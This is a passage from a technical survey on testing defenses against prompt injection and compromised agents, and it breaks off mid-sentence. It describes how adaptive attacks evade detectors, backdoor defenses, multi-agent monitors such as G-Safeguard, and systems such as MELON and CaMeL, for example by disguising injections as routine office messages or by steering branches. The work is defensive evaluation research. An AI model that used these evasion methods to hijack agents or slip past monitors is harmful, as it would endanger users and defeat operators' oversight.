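The relevant rate also depends on whether the detector is meant to find injections or successful hijacks, which are rarer because many injections fail. If one session in a thousand contained an injection and one injection in twenty succeeded, one session in 20,000 would be hijacked. The behavior-and-tools detector also flagged 21.8% of the failed attacks in AgentDrift, and some operators would want to know about such attempts.

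Because the attack rate is uncertain, precision is more informative when reported over a range of rates. The following figures use the formula above and assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay constant.

| Detector and test data | 10% attacks | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior and tools, AgentDrift | 31% | 7.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 37% | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
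| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 72% | 32% | 19% | 2.3% |

The attack rate will also change over time. An attacker who finds a method that works may use it on many sessions in a day, after months with almost no attacks.

### When false alerts are tolerable

How much a false alert matters depends on how the alert is used. Abbasi and colleagues assume that an analyst reviews flagged sessions after they end. At a 2% attack rate, the behavior-and-tools detector would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, including about 15 of the 20 attacks. A random sample of 203 sessions would include about four attacks. If the analyst has time for 203 reviews, the detector is useful even though more than nine in ten alerts are false. The review comes too late to stop the harm, but it can still show which accounts or data need attention.

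False positives would be a much bigger problem if the same detector blocked sessions automatically. It would stop about 188 harmless sessions in every 1,000. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would accept a detector that blocks even 3% of harmless use.

An operator can also use a fast detector to decide which sessions get a slower, more accurate check. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. Of the 203 flagged sessions, about 14 attacks and 9 harmless sessions would remain, so precision would rise from 7.6% to about 60%. This works only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. Two detectors trained on the same attack phrases may both flag the same security notice, so the evaluator has to measure the second check on the sessions the first one flags.

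## What happens to clusters when attacks resemble benign behavior

Hard negatives resemble attacks by accident, but attackers can also deliberately make attacks resemble benign cases. If a defense relies on finding a cluster of attacks, an attacker can try to keep that cluster from forming. Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers several years before they studied it in agents.

### Backdoor attacks on image classifiers

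In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a few altered images to the data that someone else will use to train a classifier. Each altered image contains a trigger, such as a small pattern, and is labeled with a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier works normally on ordinary images but assigns images with the trigger to that class.

Poisoned and clean images in the attacker's class usually formed two separate clusters in the classifier's latent representation, the activations just before its final layer. Many defenses relied on this separation. A defender could train a classifier on the suspect data, look for a class with two clusters, delete the suspicious cluster and retrain. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested whether attackers could prevent the separation.

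Qi and colleagues ran four such defenses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 150 poisoned images per attack. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four, removed nearly all the poisoned images of six earlier attacks. It failed against two attacks that they had designed to keep poisoned and clean images from forming separate clusters.

| Attack | Poisoned images SPECTRE removed | Attack success after retraining | Silhouette score |
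|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier attacks | 96.4–100% | 0.8–7.7% | 0.26–0.47 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.11 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class. The silhouette score is higher when two groups are more clearly separated. The other three defenses removed at most 13.3% of the poisoned images in the two new attacks.

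Visible clusters did not guarantee detection even for the six earlier attacks. All of them form separate clusters in t-SNE plots, but the Activation Clustering defense removed no poisoned images from two.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the trigger always appears with the attacker's label. The classifier learns a strong signal for the trigger, which puts the poisoned images in their own cluster. Qi and colleagues added images that had the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the classifier also had to use the rest of the image. They also weakened and varied the trigger during training. Both changes mattered, as SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adaptive-Blend's poisoned images when Qi and colleagues left out the correctly labeled images, and 28.0% when they used the ordinary trigger throughout.

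The disguise made the attack less effective. With no defense, Adaptive-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary attack it was based on. Tripling the number of correctly labeled images left SPECTRE unable to remove anything, but the attack's success rate without a defense fell to 56.5%. Both attacks became easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images.

When Qi and colleagues fitted a linear boundary using the true labels, they could still see some separation between poisoned and clean images, but a defender has to find the clusters without those labels.

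### Backdoor detectors after the adaptive attacks

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) showed that no general method can detect backdoors without assumptions about the training data. A pattern that appears mostly in one class could be a trigger or a natural feature of that class, and there is no way to tell which from the data alone. Every detector therefore depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. The paper's own detector depends on the backdoor being the strongest feature in the data.

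In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) improved their earlier detector, which follows how an image's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch had evaded that detector. The revised version uses class labels and gives more weight to the most informative layers. They report precision above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against both attacks and against a stronger one they built by adding another known poisoning method.

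*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes an attack designed to violate its central assumption, that a trigger's features differ from the natural features of the attacker's target class. The target class is "dog", and the trigger consists of pieces of a dog's face. This is a more demanding test than reusing Adaptive-Blend, which was designed against older defenses.

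### How G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN score messages

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, examined a similar assumption in defenses for groups of agents. In their experiments, a group of agents discusses a question over several rounds and usually answers by majority vote, while one or more compromised agents argue for a wrong answer. The researchers compromised these agents by changing their instructions directly, so most of the attacks are not indirect prompt injections.

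The two defenses they tested both represent the discussion as a graph, with agents as points and messages as connections.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained their detector on discussions in which they knew which agents were attackers. After each round, it works as follows:

1. A text encoder turns each agent's messages into an embedding.
2. A graph neural network combines this embedding with those of the agents that send messages to it.
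3. A classifier gives each agent a probability of being an attacker.
4. The system stops flagged agents from sending messages in the next round.

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) detects anomalous agents without using labeled attacks. Its network compresses the embeddings and connections from the current and earlier rounds, then reconstructs them. The harder an agent's messages or connections are to reconstruct, the higher its anomaly score, and the system removes the highest-scoring agent before the next round.

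Both defenses did well in their original tests. In one setup with DeepSeek-V3 agents answering commonsense questions, G-Safeguard reduced the share of agents giving wrong or malicious output after three rounds from 74.4% to 29.1%. The share was 24.7% before the agents exchanged any messages. GUARDIAN's detection rate for compromised agents, which gives more weight to early rounds, ranged from 72.3% to 92.6% across four datasets. Most of its tests used four agents, one of them compromised, so a random guess in the first round would be right 25% of the time.

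The attackers in these tests had a distinctive style. In G-Safeguard's question-answering tests, Wang, Zhang and colleagues told attackers to treat a given answer as certainly right and persuade the others, but told normal agents only to work together. In the mathematics tests, attackers had to contradict the other agents even when those agents were correct. Zhou and colleagues told attackers to be persuasive, authoritative and confident. A detector could therefore do well just by recognizing an insistent tone, and it might then miss an attacker who argues for the same wrong answer in a milder tone.

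G-Safeguard was less reliable when the attacks came from InjecAgent and reached the group through one agent's tool results. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger share of agents behaved maliciously with the defense than without it in all four communication structures. When the agents formed a chain, for example, the share was 29.2% with the defense and 20.8% without it.

### The separation rate

To describe how far attacks lie from benign messages, Zhang and colleagues define a separation rate. Let S be the set of embeddings that benign messages can have, and let dist(h, S) be the distance from an embedding h to the nearest point of S. For a random attack message with embedding h and a chosen distance c,

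Sep(c) = Pr[ dist(h, S) ≥ c ].

Sep(c) is hard to interpret without the value of c. If five attack messages lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 from their nearest benign embeddings, Sep(0.5) is 60% and Sep(0.8) is 20%.

Nobody can observe every possible benign message. The benign message nearest to an attack in a sample may be farther from it than the nearest possible one, so an estimate from a sample can make attacks look more separate than they are.

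### The acceptance-region theorem

Zhang and colleagues use these distances to show that a detector must accept some messages it has never seen. In their notation, a high score means benign, and the defense accepts a message with embedding h if its score s(h) is at least 0. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The score has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving an embedding by a distance d changes its score by at most L·d.
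- Every benign embedding scores at least g, where g is a positive number called the benign margin.

Under these assumptions, the defense accepts every message whose embedding lies within g/L of the benign set S.

To prove this, take an embedding h with dist(h, S) ≤ g/L. For any small positive number e, some benign embedding b lies within g/L + e of h. The score of b is at least g, and moving from b to h lowers it by at most L times the distance, so

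s(h) ≥ g − L·(g/L + e) = −L·e.

This holds however small e is, so s(h) cannot be negative, and the defense accepts the message.

For example, let L = 4 and g = 2, which gives a radius of 0.5. An attack message 0.3 away from a benign one scores at least 2 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.8, so the defense accepts it. For a message 0.7 away, the lower bound is −0.8, so the defense might flag it or accept it.

### What the theorem leaves open

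The paper argues that well-separated training data leads to a wide accepted region. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't follow from it. If the detector flags a training attack at distance D from the benign set, g/L must be smaller than D, or the detector would have accepted that attack. Greater separation therefore raises only the upper limit on g/L. When the nearest training attack is 3 units away, for example, g/L could be 2.9 or 0.5.

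A large margin doesn't imply a wide region either. Doubling every score doubles both g and L but leaves g/L and the detector's decisions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on how classifiers learn from separated data, but they do not measure g or L for G-Safeguard or GUARDIAN.

The assumptions also don't fit real detectors perfectly. A detector that flags even one benign message has no positive margin over the whole benign set, although the proof still holds near benign messages that score at least g. GUARDIAN removes the highest-scoring agent, so its decision depends on the other agents' scores as well as a fixed threshold. In both defenses, a message's final embedding includes information from other agents, so a message whose text looks benign may not have a benign embedding.

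Most importantly, the theorem doesn't show that the accepted region contains any harmful messages. Every useful detector has to accept messages slightly different from the benign ones it has seen, and these might all be harmless. Finding out requires testing whether attacks can stay close to benign messages and still change the group's answer.

### Three attacks that stay closer to benign messages

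Zhang and colleagues tested three such attacks. In Slow Drift, the compromised agent starts with a balanced view and moves toward the wrong answer over several rounds. In Benign Wrapper, most of the message is ordinary reasoning and only a short part promotes the wrong answer. In Chaos Seeding, the compromised agent encourages disagreement among the honest agents, so their messages spread out and its own is less unusual.

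The following averages are cosine distances, which are smaller for more similar messages.

| Messages compared | Obvious | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and honest agent | 0.236 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.205 |
| Honest agents who agree | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.109 |
| Honest agents who disagree | 0.198 | 0.152 | 0.162 | 0.239 |

The attacker's messages were farther from honest messages than disagreeing honest agents' messages were from each other under the obvious attack, but closer under Benign Wrapper and Chaos Seeding. An honest agent with an unpopular answer is hard for these defenses to distinguish from an attacker, and removing it could make the group lose the correct answer.

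The paper also reports how well an embedding outlier score identifies the compromised agent. In the first round, the result was 0.94 for the obvious attack and averaged 0.60 for the three closer ones. By the third round, the result for the obvious attack was still 0.90, but the average for the closer ones had fallen to 0.50. The paper does not name the metric here, but if it is AUROC, as in a related measurement, that average is no better than chance.

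Zhang and colleagues define each attack as an optimization problem, such as changing as many honest agents' answers as possible while staying within a set distance of benign messages. They don't describe how to solve these problems, and the example they publish is a fixed prompt. Attackers who tuned their messages against a particular detector might do better than this prompt.

### Accuracy compared with no defense

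The clearest comparison uses Llama 3.1 8B agents on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The table gives the group's accuracy in percent and, in parentheses, the change from no defense. The last row is the alternative Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Defense | No attack | Obvious | Slow Drift | Benign Wrapper | Chaos Seeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 21.4 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0 (+3.0) | 42.4 (+21.0) | 43.4 (+6.8) | 30.2 (−9.4) | 44.2 (+4.0) |
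| GUARDIAN | 67.0 (+2.0) | 34.2 (+12.8) | 32.6 (−4.0) | 30.2 (−9.4) | 35.0 (−5.2) |
| Model confidence | 68.0 (+3.0) | 62.4 (+41.0) | 62.8 (+26.2) | 48.6 (+9.0) | 46.8 (+6.6) |

G-Safeguard worked less well against attacks that resembled benign behavior. The obvious attack lowered an undefended group's accuracy by 43.6 points, and G-Safeguard recovered 48% of that loss. It recovered 24% of the loss from Slow Drift and 16% of the loss from Chaos Seeding, and under Benign Wrapper the group did worse with G-Safeguard than without it. The difference doesn't show in raw accuracy because the attacks closer to benign behavior did less damage to begin with. With G-Safeguard, the group scored 42.4% under the obvious attack, 43.4% under Slow Drift and 44.2% under Chaos Seeding.

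Without a defense, the disguised attacks are also weaker than the obvious one, which reduces accuracy to 21.4%. With G-Safeguard, the most damaging of the four attacks is Benign Wrapper, which reduces accuracy to 30.2%. G-Safeguard therefore still raises the lowest accuracy across these attacks by 8.8 points, much less than the 21.0 points measured with the obvious attack alone.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. If the test had 500 questions, the difference between two independent accuracies near 40% would have a margin of error of about six points, so G-Safeguard's 4.0-point gain could be due to chance.

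Across three models and three question sets, G-Safeguard improved the average result under the closer attacks in six of nine combinations. It raised scores on grade-school mathematics by 2.8 to 8.7 points but lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 38.3% to 23.3%. GUARDIAN helped in only two of the nine combinations. The paper gives results for the obvious attack only on MMLU with Llama, so readers can't tell how much protection the closer attacks removed in the other combinations.

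The experiment also does not establish why the defenses failed. Zhang and colleagues do not report training G-Safeguard on the closer attacks. A retrained version might detect differences in the embeddings that the original missed, as the linear boundary did for backdoored images. If retraining did not improve detection, that would be stronger evidence that the embeddings lack the information needed to identify these attacks.

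### Model confidence as an alternative

The proposed alternative uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes a message. The entropy at each point is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when many tokens are plausible. The defense averages the highest entropies in the message and converts the result into a confidence score, which is low when entropy is high. It then either withholds low-confidence messages or shows each message's score to the other agents and tells them to discount uncertain ones.

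The defense improved average accuracy under the closer attacks in all nine combinations, by 5.6 to 19.1 points. Some of the improvement may come from filtering out ordinary mistakes. For GPT-4o mini on the reasoning tasks, the defense raised accuracy by 11.3 points under attack and by 7.0 points with no attacker.

The attackers in these tests always argued for a wrong answer, and earlier research had found that wrong answers often come with low confidence. The score may therefore detect errors more than malice. A hijacked mail assistant could forward a login code with high confidence, because the action requires no false statement. The defense also needs token probabilities from every agent's model, which some commercial services do not provide.

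Confidence became less informative as the discussion continued. For the closer attacks, its ability to identify the compromised agent fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.66 in the second and 0.55 in the third. Honest agents had begun to repeat the attacker's claims, which made their messages harder to distinguish from the attacker's. When the system withheld low-confidence messages from the start, the figure fell only from 0.84 to 0.75.

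AUROC fell faster when more agents could communicate directly. In a fully connected group, it dropped below the paper's cutoff in the first round, and the attacker's answer won 48% of the time by the end. In a chain, it didn't drop below the cutoff until the third round, and the attacker's answer won 18% of the time. A defense that waits for several rounds of evidence may therefore act after the evidence has weakened.

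Zhang and colleagues designed their three attacks to make embeddings less useful, so the comparison favors the confidence defense, which uses a different signal. They did not test this defense against an adaptive attacker, who would know about the confidence score and look for misleading messages that the model writes with little uncertainty.

Trying to make attacks resemble benign behavior could matter a great deal. The padding test by Abbasi and colleagues suggests this, because just lengthening the injected text cut one trace detector's recall to 3.3%.

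## Defenses that passed fixed tests and later failed

An adaptive attack is developed against a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works or feedback from it. An attacker who can experiment on the defense doesn't have to guess which changes will make an attack look harmless. Many defenses that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list have failed against adaptive attacks, first in image classification and later in language models.

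### Image classifiers from 2017 to 2020

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting such images and evaded all of them. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but none when the attacker took it into account, which required alterations only about 10% larger. The detectors relied on properties of the particular attacks their developers had tested, which the developers had mistaken for properties of all adversarial examples.

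*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them disrupted the gradients that attackers use to decide how to change an image. This made the standard attacks' search fail, but adversarial examples still existed, and better search methods defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, which are meant to target the specific defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen of these defenses, and its attacks still got past all of them. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own.

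### Eight defenses for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, ran this kind of test on two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama 3 8B. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent and tried eight defenses:

- Three were detectors: a fine-tuned classifier, a language model that answers whether a text contains an injection, and a filter for improbable text.
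- Four changed the agent's input by adding a warning, putting delimiters around tool results, repeating the user's request or paraphrasing outside content.
- One fine-tuned the agent on attacks that it had resisted.

Two of the input changes didn't suit the Llama agent, which left 14 combinations of agent and defense. The attack adds a string to the injected instruction and adjusts it until the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool. Against a detector, the researchers also adjusted the string to lower the detection score. The attack succeeded in more than half of cases for all 14 combinations. Ordinary injections had succeeded in 56% of cases against the undefended Vicuna agent and in 9% against the Llama agent.

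Some of that increase occurs because an optimized string is a stronger attack than a plain instruction, even on an undefended agent. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of targeting the defense by also testing strings they had optimized without considering the defense.

| Defense | Agent | Success, defense ignored | Success, defense considered |
|---|---|---|---|
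| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for improbable text | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama | 8% | 54% |

The detectors lost nearly all their recall on adaptive attacks. The fine-tuned classifier flagged 61% of ordinary injections but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

The attackers in this study had full access to the internals of both the agent and the defense, which few real attackers would have. Both models were small. Zhan and colleagues tested each defense on its own, so a combination might have done better. The attackers also optimized their strings only for the agent's next action, so thefts that needed two actions succeeded less often than attacks that needed one.

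### Twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a larger test of twelve defenses, mostly using attacks that need no access to a model's internals. In their main attack on agents, a language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text based on the agent's responses. They also used reinforcement learning, a gradient-based method and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and chose whatever they thought would work best against each defense.

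Eight of the twelve defenses protect agents, and Nasr and colleagues tested these on 80 AgentDojo cases. The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack template with the adaptive search. The agent is Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, where the defense, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model (a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections).

| Defense | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | User tasks completed, no attack |
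|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

A low success rate for a fixed attack may be due more to the model than to the defense. Nasr and colleagues report rates as low as 1% for the prompting defenses. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting used with MetaSecAlign, a model that held the fixed attack to 5% without Spotlighting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the rate only from 30% to 28%. An evaluator who tested Spotlighting only on MetaSecAlign, and never ran the model without it, could have credited Spotlighting with nearly all of the protection.

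### Prompting defenses

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. The fixed attack tested this with a single template, which tells the agent to carry out the attacker's action before the user's task. The adaptive search could rewrite the text for each case, and many of its attacks presented the attacker's action as a prerequisite for the user's task. Reminding the model of that task does not stop such an attack, and at least 95% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against each defense.

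The third prompting defense, RPO, is meant to prevent jailbreaks and uses a prompt optimized to block a collection of known attacks. Reinforcement learning found new attacks that worked in 98% of cases, and the gradient-based method succeeded in 96%.

### Training defenses

StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers train models on examples of attacks and assume that a model that resists those examples will also resist attacks that look different. A test whose attacks resemble the training examples can't check that assumption, for the same reason that a random split can't show whether a detector works on data from a new source.

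MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, often by imitating instructions from the system's operator.

Training on attacks can help if developers keep generating new ones against the model as it learns. This method, adversarial training, is one of the few defenses for image classifiers that have survived adaptive tests. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't protect against kinds of alteration the model wasn't trained on.

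### Detectors

The four detectors score the text that reaches the agent. Their developers assumed that injections differ detectably from harmless text. During the search, the attacking model could see the detector's confidence score and whether each attempt had been flagged. The attacks succeeded in at least 90% of cases against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard.

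PIGuard did better, but the agent completed only 39% of user tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Protect AI reduced completed tasks just as much and still let 90% of the attacks succeed, so blocking a lot of content doesn't by itself stop attackers. The same researchers built PIGuard and NotInject, and they had worked to reduce false alarms on trigger words. They measured those false alarms on single prompts, and the drop in completed tasks suggests that the improvement didn't carry over to the emails and documents that agents read.

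### Defenses that rely on a secret

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to an injection. This works only if an injection has the same effect regardless of which request the agent is working on.

Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defense. Some attacks happened to work only in the run that included the user's request. When the attacking model was given MELON's design, it quickly found injections that take effect only if the agent is working on that request, and success rose to 95%. The fixed attacks could not have exposed this weakness because none of them depended on the user's request.

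Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, Data Sentinel flags the text as an injection. Its developers had tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find texts that leave the key intact but redefine the task, for example by turning a question about sentiment into one about spam. The model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. As with the thirteen image defenses in 2020, the developers' adaptive tests had been too weak.

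### What the successful attacks looked like

Nasr and colleagues found no strategy that was new to the field. Many of the successful injections read like routine office messages. They cited a company policy, asked for a log entry or a confirmation, or said a list was incomplete until someone requested the full version. They rarely told the agent to ignore the user.

Real companies send messages like these every day. A detector that flagged the attack messages would also flag the harmless ones, and the detectors in this test were already blocking many harmless tasks. As with the hard negatives, a detector can't tell from the text alone whether the user wants the action.

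*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures of all four families to defenses basing their decisions on text that the attacker controls, or on the behavior that this text causes. The attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change whatever the defense examines.

### How far these results reach

Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defenses. They followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks and definitions of success differ. Even within AgentDojo, results depend heavily on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini and no defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Spotlighting lowered the adaptive search's success rate to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. The researchers expect repeated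 searches would raise these rates, since results varied a lot between runs.

The search had no tight limit on computing power, because the aim was to find out whether a defense can be beaten at all. Most successes came early. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the cases in which the search failed after 800 queries, so they understate the effort for the harder cases. Success would also be harder for an attacker who, unlike the search, gets no feedback from a company's agent.

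In the human contest, participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the participants' figure counts a scenario as broken if any of them succeeded, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. If those rates carried over to real attackers, MELON would stop most casual attempts, but a persistent attacker would still get through.

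Nasr and colleagues call detectors useful, though limited, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. A detector that fails every adaptive test may still protect an operator who mainly faces copied attack phrases.

### Retests in 2026

He and colleagues retested seven of these defenses with six adaptive attacks on two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack against each defense had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between these two averages was 11.5 percentage points. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks reached up to 50%.

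These gaps are smaller than those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and they may partly come from the choice of cases. He et al. measured fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on 40, which they selected for each model because it was vulnerable on them. The same attack could score higher on those 40 cases because they are easier to attack.

They also propose their own defense, RETA, which uses a varied set of generated attacks to train the model to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from the user's request. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 10% of cases, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. Comparing actions with the request, as AlignmentCheck also does, is more promising than recognizing attack text. But RETA's developers ran these tests themselves, as did the developers of most of the defenses that later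 failed.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that defending models resisted fewer attacks as the attacking model became more capable. On the 80 AgentDojo scenarios that Nasr and colleagues had used, an existing automated attack broke 2, while an adaptive one broke 6 within 25 queries to the defending model. Six of 80 is far below the 2025 results, but the earlier search could use up to 800 queries and attacked different models.

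In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defense setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception was a filter in ordinary application code that checked each response before the user received it, and it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Guarding a few known secrets is much easier than supervising an agent with many tools, but no text could change the filter's rules, and other defenses can share that advantage.

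### Restricting what untrusted data can trigger

Some defenses for agents also enforce their rules outside the model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its parts. For the supplier's message and the calendar from the first section, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds the supplier's latest message, extracts the proposed time and creates a calendar event.
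2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model reads the message and returns the time. This model has no tools, and it can't send instructions back to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels the time with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels of the arguments and allows or denies the call.

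The program contains no step that looks for the login code or mails it, so the attack fails however the attacker words it. The defense doesn't depend on recognizing the text as an attack, so rewording helps the attacker much less than it would against a detector.

The attacker can still influence the values the second model returns. In this example, the worst outcome is a meeting at the wrong time. But if the user had asked the agent to send a file to the address given in the message, the attacker could supply a different address. The labels and policies are meant to catch this kind of attack.

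### What CaMeL guarantees

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner decides which calls the program contains, in what order and under what conditions. Separating the planner from untrusted data guarantees this. Data-flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch runs. This depends on policies that someone has to write to fit the task.

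An attacker can exploit the gap without adding any new action. If the program pays an invoice when a message says it's overdue, the attacker only has to send a message saying so. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among paths that the plan already allows. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents and has the same limit, since untrusted data can still select a path in the overall plan even though it can't add one.

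Branch steering is a bigger problem for agents that control a computer by clicking on the screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but the coordinates of a click reveal little about what it will do. Foerster and colleagues built fake cookie notices into advertisements, and an agent that followed its plan correctly could click one and land on the attacker's website.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists further gaps in CaMeL. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent an injection from producing a misleading summary, because that involves no tool call. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two ways to leak information indirectly, one of them through error messages that the attacker triggers. And if a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planner will treat it as trusted.

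### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection attack of the kinds it covers succeeded. It used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Narisetty and colleagues report these results from CaMeL's developers.

The loss can be much larger when the planner can't predict what the agent will find. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The average plan grew from about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo to 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because it had to cover every screen the agent might see. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance, even without the policies on data.

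Some requests don't fit the design. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the planner can't write down the right actions in advance because they are in the untrusted text. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve such actions. Narisetty and colleagues point out that attackers can then try to deceive the user, who may also get tired of reading the approval requests.

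### Whether restrictions survive adaptive attacks

CaMeL was not among the twelve defenses tested in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so its absence from the list of broken defenses is not evidence that it passed the same test. Nasr and colleagues left out defenses that plan before reading untrusted data because the paper's attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the selected cases. They suggest testing such defenses on tasks where the right actions depend partly on that data.

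Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments are allowed. A language model writes these rules and can update them as the agent works, so the attack was meant to make that model permit the harmful call. The test used Qwen2.5-7B as the agent in three AgentDojo applications.

| Condition | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
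|---|---|---|
| No defense, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers acknowledge that the test was also weak. They used a single attack template written by hand, and its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without a defense. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds its own products on this kind of defense, though they describe the result as preliminary. They didn't try attacks that reach the goal using only actions the rules permit, which an attacker who knows the rules would naturally try next.

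## How to run a test in which the attacker adapts

The adaptive test of Progent used a single hand-written template, so the attack's low success rate could mean that the defense is strong or that the attacker was weak. Readers can tell which only if the evaluators describe the attacker, show that it can hijack an undefended agent, and report how many attempts it made.

### Describe the attacker

Evaluators should write down what the attacker wants, controls and knows before testing starts. For the mail assistant from the first section, the description could be:

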